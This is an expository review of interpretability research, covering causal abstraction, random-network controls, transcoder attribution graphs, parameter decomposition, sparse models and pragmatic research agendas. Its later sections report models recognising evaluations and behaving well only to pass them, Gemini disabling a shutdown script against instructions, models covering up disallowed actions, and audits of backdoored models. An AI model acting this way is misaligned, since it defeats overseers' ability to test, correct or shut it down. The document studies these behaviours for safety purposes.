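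Geiger and colleagues base their defence of causal abstraction on this idea. They compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map gives real control over the network's output. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation.

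Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows that point up or down. An explanation that covers only the shapes and faces already tested would not support that prediction. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as the same question about prices in another currency.

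Researchers could also penalise a map for its complexity, but they would have to decide how much accuracy should make up for how much complexity. They debated the same trade-off for probes, which can memorise their labels, and Sutter and colleagues note that the debate was never resolved. Comparing maps of several sizes is still informative. Early in Pythia's training, only the more powerful maps worked reliably, while by the end a map with one or two layers was enough. Training therefore made the algorithm's variable easier to find, which the eight-layer map's scores alone would not have shown.

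### Two algorithms in five neurons

All three responses blame an over-powerful map. But several explanations can fit even when each variable corresponds to a single neuron. Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1:

P = ReLU(A − B), Q = ReLU(B − A), R = ReLU(A + B − 1)

U = P + Q + R, V = R

output = U − V

where any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| A, B | P, Q, R | U, V | Output |
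|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

One algorithm for XOR checks whether "A without B" (P) or "B without A" (Q) is true. Another checks whether "at least one" (U) and "not both" (V) are true. Both algorithms pass every interchange intervention. For example, copying P from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1, as the first algorithm predicts. Copying V from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0, as the second predicts.

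Someone who looks at all five neurons can see that the network computes one pair of variables and then the other. Each algorithm leaves out part of this computation, and a perfect IIA does not show that anything is missing.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for cases where several causal explanations fit the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then explained it using the two approaches researchers usually take.

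The researchers first looked for circuits by testing every subset of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

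Other networks showed the same problem. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. In statistical terms, the explanation was not identifiable, because the evidence fit more than one.

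Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which must do many things with the same neurons, are less ambiguous than these small ones. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so the number of explanations that would fit one is unknown. This variety within a single network differs from the variety in the bracket-matching task, which different networks can solve with different attention patterns.

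### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to depend on the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would show an effect by luck.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the explanations must reflect something other than learning, such as the input, the method or chance.

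The paper's remedy begins with a control. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 100 copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

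The test changed the results of some ordinary probing experiments. Probes on every layer of BERT could predict whether a film review was positive much better than by guessing, but the trained model was not significantly better than the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it was significantly better only in the middle layers.

BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. A random network also gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive and negative reviews. The control measures how much the trained layers add to the information already in the words. In another experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the embeddings of Pythia-160M, with an R² of about 0.45. When the researchers kept these embeddings but randomised all later layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained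 layers did significantly better than the randomised ones, but most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

A random control would also have revealed the problem with the powerful maps in the Pythia experiment, since they scored just as well on untrained models. But it would not help choose between the two algorithms for the XOR network above. A random network would be very unlikely to contain what either algorithm describes, so both would pass.

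For such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. They would then report how uncertain the result is, and report all the best explanations if several do equally well.

The paper uses a tiny network to show why the choice of questions matters. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. If researchers judge a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking the output, then A alone, B alone, and A and B together all count as perfect circuits. Preferring the simplest circuit leaves A and B tied and discards the only circuit that includes both.

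A researcher can distinguish these explanations by asking what the output becomes when the input is 0 and A is set to 1. The output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Adding questions can reduce the number of explanations that are exactly right, but never increase it. The questions to add were obvious in this network, but finding the right ones in a large model, where a backup may operate only in some contexts, is an unsolved problem.

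### Whether one explanation is enough

Some ambiguity is harmless. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes how a causal abstraction carries over when someone rewrites a network in different coordinates. The map from the network to the abstraction looks different in the new coordinates, but the causal explanation is the same.

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that real disagreement between explanations may be harmless too. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe a planet's motion differently but give identical predictions, so nobody has to choose between them to launch a satellite. On this view, if people want explanations so that they can predict and control a model, any explanation that allows this is good enough.

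That argument is sound if the explanations agree about everything people will use them for, but researchers establish agreement only on the inputs and interventions they have tried. In the network with two copies of X, circuits A and B both predict the model's ordinary behaviour perfectly. An engineer who wanted to remove that behaviour and trusted the circuit with only A would disable A, and the behaviour would continue because of B.

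Geiger and colleagues point out that people rarely want to understand only a fixed network on a fixed set of inputs. They also want to know what it will do in new situations and after further training, and two explanations that fit the current network equally well may lead to different predictions in both cases.

People who think a network contains a single true algorithm have an even stronger reason to look for evidence that rules out the alternatives, but someone who wants only useful predictions should also look for it whenever the alternatives would lead to different actions. Writing down the alternatives often makes this evidence easier to find. For example, "add x and y first" and "add y and z first" give the same sum for every input but predict 13 and 16 after the same kind of swap, so a researcher who has thought of both knows to test them with that swap.

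## Rebuilding or decomposing the network to trace whole computations

A researcher has to think of a possible step, such as adding x and y first, before testing whether a network takes it, and nobody can list in advance all the steps a large model might take. Some researchers therefore try to break a whole network into readable pieces, so that they can trace any output back to the prompt without guessing the steps beforehand.

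Researchers have tried three approaches to tracing whole computations. The first keeps the trained model and adds a second network that imitates its MLPs using more readable units. Researchers must then show that the imitation works the same way as the original. The second, parameter decomposition, keeps the model's architecture and splits its weights into parts, so researchers must show that the model really uses those parts separately. The third trains a new model in a form that people can read. Researchers must then show that the new model is capable enough to be useful, or that ordinary models work similarly.

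### Imitating the MLPs

Once researchers freeze a model's attention weights, the MLPs are the main nonlinear part left. Transcoders replace the MLPs and reproduce each one's output with a few active features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Anthropic's models. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

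f(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1, ℓ) f(1) + D(2, ℓ) f(2) + … + D(ℓ, ℓ) f(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, f(ℓ) holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitated output. JumpReLU replaces values below a threshold with zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to bring ŷ close to the real output while penalizing active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

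An obvious test is to replace all the MLPs with the transcoder. In an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts where the model's top prediction was wrong or had a probability above 80 percent, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

The model rebuilt with transcoders is still too inaccurate to explain a particular output, so researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee the same output as the original model, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute it in the same way.

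In the corrected version, the influence of one active feature on another is simple to calculate:

edge(s, t) = strength of s × weight from s to t

The edges into feature t add up to its total input before the threshold is applied. Suppose a feature detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It might receive 2 × 1.5 = 3 from an "ends in 6" feature, 1 × 2 = 2 from an "ends in 9" feature, and −1 from the corrections, for a total of 4. If its threshold is 2.5, it becomes active, but it would not if either digit were missing.

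These edges make up the attribution graph, and even a short prompt can produce millions of them. The researchers keep only the edges with the most influence on the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", the graph has three main paths. One works out the last digit, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". Another estimates the sum from the rough size of the two numbers, and a third makes a somewhat more precise estimate. Near the end, features for a sum of about 92 combine with features for a last digit of 5 to give 95.

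The features that pair a 6 with a 9 are necessary because of how transcoder features work. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of what it gets from each number:

input(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c

Suppose a single feature could detect directly that a sum is 5. It would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But for any a, b and c,

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

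If both inputs on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, such as features for particular pairs of digits.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the path for the last digit but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, so using the remaining digit twice doesn't explain both answers, since 6 + 6 would have given 92. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not the new digit.

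### From one prompt to a general explanation

Addition is unusually easy to check because the researchers could test every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They corrected several of their labels this way. For example, they had labelled a "6 plus 9" feature as a feature for any sum ending in 5, based on ordinary text. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to catch.

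In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason graphs fail is that corrections enter them as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a request for malware that had some of its words scrambled. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how Claude had recognised the request as harmful.

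Frozen attention causes other failures, which QK attribution was meant to address. A graph also normally includes only active features. Claude has "can't answer" features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Explaining why Claude invented an answer may require knowing why a "can't answer" feature was inactive, but that feature would not be in the graph.

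Even a good graph describes the computation for only one prompt, because its edges depend on that prompt's attention weights and other prompts may activate different features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew.

They also tried to read the connections between features directly, without reference to any prompt. This worked for features active during addition, but in general, interference produced large weights even between features that are never active together. For example, a feature that promotes the names of games had strong connections to features with no clear relation to games. Giving more weight to pairs that are often active together made the connections easier to interpret, but it also hides cases in which one feature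 suppresses another, because those two are rarely active together.

The evidence that these graphs match the original model is mixed. The influence of one feature on another in the graph predicted fairly well what happened in the model when the researchers ablated the first feature (a rank correlation of 0.72). When they made the same change in the corrected version and in the original model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged more in later layers.

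Some differences come from the design of the transcoder. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this path to features in layer 1, because a single feature can write to many layers. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the original model does amplify "Copenhagen" step by step.

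Researchers could avoid imitating the model by building graphs from its own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did substantially worse than transcoders on their measures, but Arora and colleagues later found that, in other models, neurons were about as sparse as learned features. The choice between neurons and learned features is therefore less clear than it seemed in 2025.

Outside researchers can now make such graphs too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for open models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes training a cross-layer transcoder for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight GPUs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses transcoders on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the replacement's top token matched the original's 98.7 percent of the time. The 50 percent figure for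 the 18-layer model came from deliberately difficult prompts, so the two are not comparable.

### Splitting the weights instead

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by means that the MLP does not use. Parameter decomposition reduces this risk because every piece it produces is a piece of the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

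W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

When the matrix acts on a vector x, each part contributes u(v · x), which is the vector u scaled by how much of x lies along v. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can separate features in superposition. The leftover Δ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of its parts, and training keeps it small.

There are endlessly many ways to split a matrix like this. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, looks for one that meets four requirements:

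- The parts add up to the model's actual weights.
- As few parts as possible are needed on any given input.
- The needed parts are enough to produce the output, whichever of the other parts are also present.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

To decide which parts are needed, the researchers train a second network that gives every part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. They then multiply the part by a number m, where

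g ≤ m ≤ 1

A part with an importance of 1 has to stay as it is. Removing any amount of a part with an importance of 0 should hardly change the output. The researchers choose some values of m at random and search for others that do as much damage as possible, then train to reduce the damage. They call the method adversarial because of this search.

Removing all the unneeded parts at once and checking that the output stays the same would be easier, but this test can miss needed parts that cancel each other out. Suppose part A adds 3 to a logit and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would count as unneeded, although removing either one alone moves the logit by 3. Under the stricter requirement, both count as needed.

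A decomposition that explains nothing could also pass the easier test. For every text in the training data, someone could invent a part that produces the model's output on that text, mark it as needed only there, and add one final part to make the total equal the real weights. With only the marked part present, the output would always be right, but the parts would be a lookup table. Adding some of the other texts' parts would ruin the output, so this decomposition fails the stricter requirement.

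The same requirement should let researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts is enough for one prompt and a different set is enough for another, the two sets together should still work on both. Researchers could then build up from single prompts to a general account, which is difficult with attribution graphs based on transcoders.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. Of the 38,912 parts, about 10,000 were live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. An average token needed 205 of them.

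With all the parts present, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the needed parts, it rose to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The third requirement also holds only approximately. A 20-step search for the most harmful combination of unneeded parts changed the output moderately, but a 320-step search ruined it. The researchers argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, because a long enough search can exploit meaningless interference between parts, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

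Encouragingly, the number of live parts hardly depended on how many were available. When the researchers provided from half to four times as many parts as in the main run, between 6,500 and 7,000 were live each time. (This count used a different threshold, which required a part to be active at least once in a million tokens.) By contrast, the number of live transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number available, largely because features split into narrower ones.

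The number of parts is stable, but the parts themselves vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with different random seeds and matched each part with its closest counterpart in the other run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for both the directions the parts read from and those they write to, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, at 0.61 to 0.81. The researchers suggest that there may be many equally good decompositions, in which case a part from one of them is not the unique mechanism behind a behaviour.

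Parameter decomposition at first seemed to beat transcoders, because it increased the loss less for a given number of active units. But it was trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer separately. Once the transcoders were also trained to preserve the final output, this lead disappeared. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for parameter decomposition.

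But the transcoders performed this well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on the original model's residual stream raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when the stream already contained errors from earlier transcoders. Those trained with the errors did badly without them, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for each other's mistakes. Parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition, so its remaining advantage is consistency.

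### Parts that span several attention heads

Parameter decomposition treats attention in the same way as MLPs. A layer's query matrix contains the weights of all its heads, so a part of that matrix can belong to one head or to several. If u and v describe a query part, and u′ and v′ a key part, a head's attention score is a sum over all such pairs:

score(i, j) = Σ (v · xᵢ) × (u · u′) × (v′ · xⱼ)

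This leaves out a constant factor and the effect of the distance between the two positions. The formula resembles QK attribution but uses pairs of weight parts instead of pairs of features.

In the model's second layer, one query part and one key part were active on nearly every token. In more than one head, their interaction was strongest at short distances, which should make those heads attend to recent words. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent words in all the heads that had been attending to them, while removing any other query part had no noticeable effect. This is good evidence that one part directs several heads at once. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from those words, which might be why the model uses more than one head.

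The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation and line breaks, but at longer distances. A different query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and has an effect mainly when "it" or "there" came earlier. Together with a key part for "it", this second query part detects phrases such as "it is", but it can also attend from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

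Attention superposition requires a layer to have more jobs than heads. This layer has six heads, 15 live query parts and 48 live key parts, but several parts may belong to the same job, so these results are not the missing example of superposition.

### Six parts or 150

The researchers also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". They looked for the smallest set of parts that would preserve this prediction, once by simply removing all the others and once by also searching for harmful combinations of the others:

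| Test used to choose the parts | Parts kept | Probability of "her" with only these parts | Probability after a search for harmful combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all the others | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Also search for harmful combinations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two paths that are easy to understand. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other uses the verb to predict a pronoun. The paths also work for "The lady lost". But they leave out how the model handles other possible answers, which is why they give "her" a higher probability than the original model's 0.586. Restoring some of the other parts can make the prediction collapse.

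Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the earlier work on circuits has underestimated their size in this way. Their larger graph is a better account, but they did not try to understand all 150 of its parts. Its edges measure only how strongly one part influenced another on that prompt, so nobody could use them to recompute the output without the model.

If the parts are real units of the computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. The researchers found a part active mainly at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would write surprised faces. The edit worked without any training examples, but a standard method that trains a small change to the weights did better with 947 examples. With ten examples, that method did less harm to the surrounding text than the manual edit did, but more harm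 to text in general. The researchers say they picked this case because the model had parts devoted to emoticons, so it may be much easier than most edits.

The main limitation is scale. Kimi K3 has about 42,000 times as many parameters as the model in this study. The researchers suggest decomposing a larger model only for a narrow range of text, which might take much less compute but would miss parts of the model that matter for other text.

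### Training models to be readable

A model trained to be readable from the start doesn't need to be decomposed afterward. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the best-known attempt. After every training step, the OpenAI researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

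The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task while the rest of the model stayed at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the circuit's task.

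The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model then outputs the same type of mark.

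Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. Over ten tokens, a list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the circuit can distinguish them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05, and the circuit would probably predict one closing bracket instead of two.

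The full model did make this error on long lists. So did ordinary models of similar ability, which the researchers had not expected. Extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite error. These successful predictions about unmodified models are strong evidence for the explanation.

Even here, sparsity leaves some things hard to read. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and smaller ones have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have found this circuit without knowing the task. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of work.

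These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its readability. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a leading model.

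They therefore want to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but not yet that they process it in the same steps.

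Later work has looked at smaller units, down to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, while the weights of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model, generally cannot.

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, leaves the weights dense and changes what an attention head can copy. Each number in a value vector passes through a sigmoid, which limits it to between 0 and 1:

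v = σ(W_V x)

One can then read each number as the degree to which some property is present. An earlier version forced the heads' outputs to correspond to words, but the outputs stopped responding to context. Limiting the values and leaving the outputs free worked better. In five designs with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 percent of the value numbers responded clearly to particular contexts. The designs performed about as well as a conventional model, although Oskin trained each one only once.

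Oskin also built a model that combines this kind of attention with MLP units that compute logical operations, such as "A and B" or "A but not B". Given "it was the best of times, it was the", the model produced "worst", which Oskin traced to a unit that combines a superlative with a negation. Knowing that a unit computes "A and B" only partly explains it, because A and B can still be polysemantic. The design also does not explain why a head attends where it does.

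The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Transcoders | Parameter decomposition | Readable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Features of a second network that imitates the MLPs | Rank-one parts of the model's own weight matrices | Sparsely connected neurons and channels, or units for simple logical operations |
| Treatment of attention | Frozen for each prompt in the basic method | Split into parts that can span several heads | Sparse like the other weights; in Oskin's designs, only the values change |
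| Evidence of faithfulness | Same top token on about half of difficult prompts; interventions usually have roughly the predicted effect | Output survives moderate searches for harmful combinations of unneeded parts, but not long ones | For weight-sparse models, small circuits are necessary and sufficient for simple tasks, and one predicted new errors |
| Largest model tried | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed); 14 billion parameters among the open models above | 67 million parameters | Tens of millions of nonzero weights; 125 million parameters for Oskin's designs |

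## How complete an explanation has to be

None of these three approaches gives a full account of a leading model, and researchers disagree about whether anyone needs one. Part of the trouble is that they judge explanations by four different standards:

| Standard | What people can do with the explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Account for all of the model's behaviour on a stated range of inputs | Keep only the parts the explanation covers and measure how much of the behaviour remains |
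| Prediction | Forecast what the model will do on new inputs | Write down the forecasts first, then run the model |
| Control | Change a behaviour by editing the model's internals | Make the edit, then check both the target and whatever should have stayed the same |
| Usefulness | Do a stated task better | Compare the result with the best other method for the same effort |

An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. A full record of the arithmetic behind "8" is complete for that prompt but does not predict the output for the next one. The word "Spanish" in a readout predicted which language Claude would continue in, but replacing it with "French" did not change that language. An accurate explanation can also stop being useful when someone finds an easier way to do the task.

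A high completeness score can also mislead. Suppose a coding model sabotages one task in 10,000. A description of how it handles the other 9,999 accounts for 99.99 percent of its behaviour but doesn't help an auditor looking for sabotage, who would much rather have a description of the one remaining case.

Control often works only on inputs like those the researchers tried. Lee, Liu and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

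### Neuron descriptions by all four standards

The neuron descriptions that AI agents wrote for Tigges and colleagues do well by some of these standards and less well by others.

The best evidence on completeness is that simulated activations undid 73 percent of the repairable damage, tested one neuron at a time. Replacing every neuron at once would be much harder, because each layer would receive inputs that the simulations below it had already distorted. Transcoders had the same problem.

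The descriptions predicted very well when a neuron would fire, though only against random text, which is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues listed three findings that would have counted against neurons: that few have an identifiable role, that no short description covers the inputs that produce their extreme activations, or that descriptions cannot predict their firing. All three concern individual neurons. Predicting what the model will write is a different test because it requires combining the descriptions of many neurons.

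The agents could write text that made neurons fire unusually strongly, but this controls neurons only through the prompt. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested direct edits on other open models. They treat a neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts, so a researcher can add the same vector by hand. Adding these vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

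How useful an explanation is depends on what other methods are available. To detect harmful text, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and the words the Jacobian lens gives for their outputs. These neurons usually performed worse than trained classifiers but better than simple searches, and they need no labels or further training. They are therefore a sensible choice for detecting a new kind of misuse until someone has collected examples of it, after which a trained classifier is usually better.

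### Why two leading teams changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. It now picks a safety problem, finds a task on today's models that stands in for it, and measures progress on that task.

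One reason was that the team felt it had learned little from its earlier measurements. It had tracked how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the researchers could not tell from a given error what an autoencoder could or could not do. Results on practical tasks were clearer. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to generalize better to new kinds of data, and they mostly did not.

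Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The steering only partly corrected the problem, so 8 percent may not be the true rate either. But even without knowing how the model recognises a test, the researchers learned that they could not trust the 0 percent result. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken a lot of effort to develop, did no better than the simple vector.

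DeepMind researchers needed even less in an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where they predicted and corrected its behaviour without examining any activations. Gemini was solving maths problems in a terminal when it received notice that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

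Neither task required a complete explanation, but this does not show that a complete explanation is impossible. Nanda, Engels and colleagues cannot rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment, and they do not want all of it to stop. They still rate autoencoders highly for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

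Some readers think the new approach will discourage important science. One commenter on the post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their work would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that tools that use a model's internals have extra overhead and must then compete with methods that don't have it. Only work that wins this comparison survives, and that may exclude the work that produced understanding. The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, though its members disagree about how much. They expect too many researchers to choose such work anyway because it is enjoyable. The objection is reasonable, since a long project may not improve results on any task for years. But the autoencoder work shows the opposite danger, that researchers can spend months improving a score without knowing what it means.

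A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand a network's mechanisms fully by splitting the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

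Lindsey's reasons suggest a greater need for internal tools than the Gemini example does. Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because it had written down the conflict. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. In such cases, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning may not show this.

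### Findings that outputs did not reveal

Potts (2025) defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* but could not point to a clear success for internal tools in safety work as of August 2025. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to find or fix the problem.

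There are better examples now. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

activation → description → rebuilt activation

Both models start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that Claude sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. The researchers confirmed their audit findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool also did better than the baselines.

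Other methods were needed because training didn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the describing model can make things up. These descriptions are poor explanations by the standard of completeness, but an auditor can still use them as leads.

Outputs can also make a model look safer than it is. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods that lowered models' scores on cybersecurity questions, but most of the methods appeared only to hide the knowledge. The methods that generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, a special response that certain inputs trigger.

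The auditing methods, which compare neurons before and after further training, were developed on models with known faults. Some had backdoors, some misbehaved broadly after training on a narrow task, and some had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Further training had largely reused functions that the neurons already had, which may be why descriptions of neurons were helpful. But these faults were all introduced deliberately, and an auditor of an ordinary model does not know whether it has any.

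### The argument from complexity

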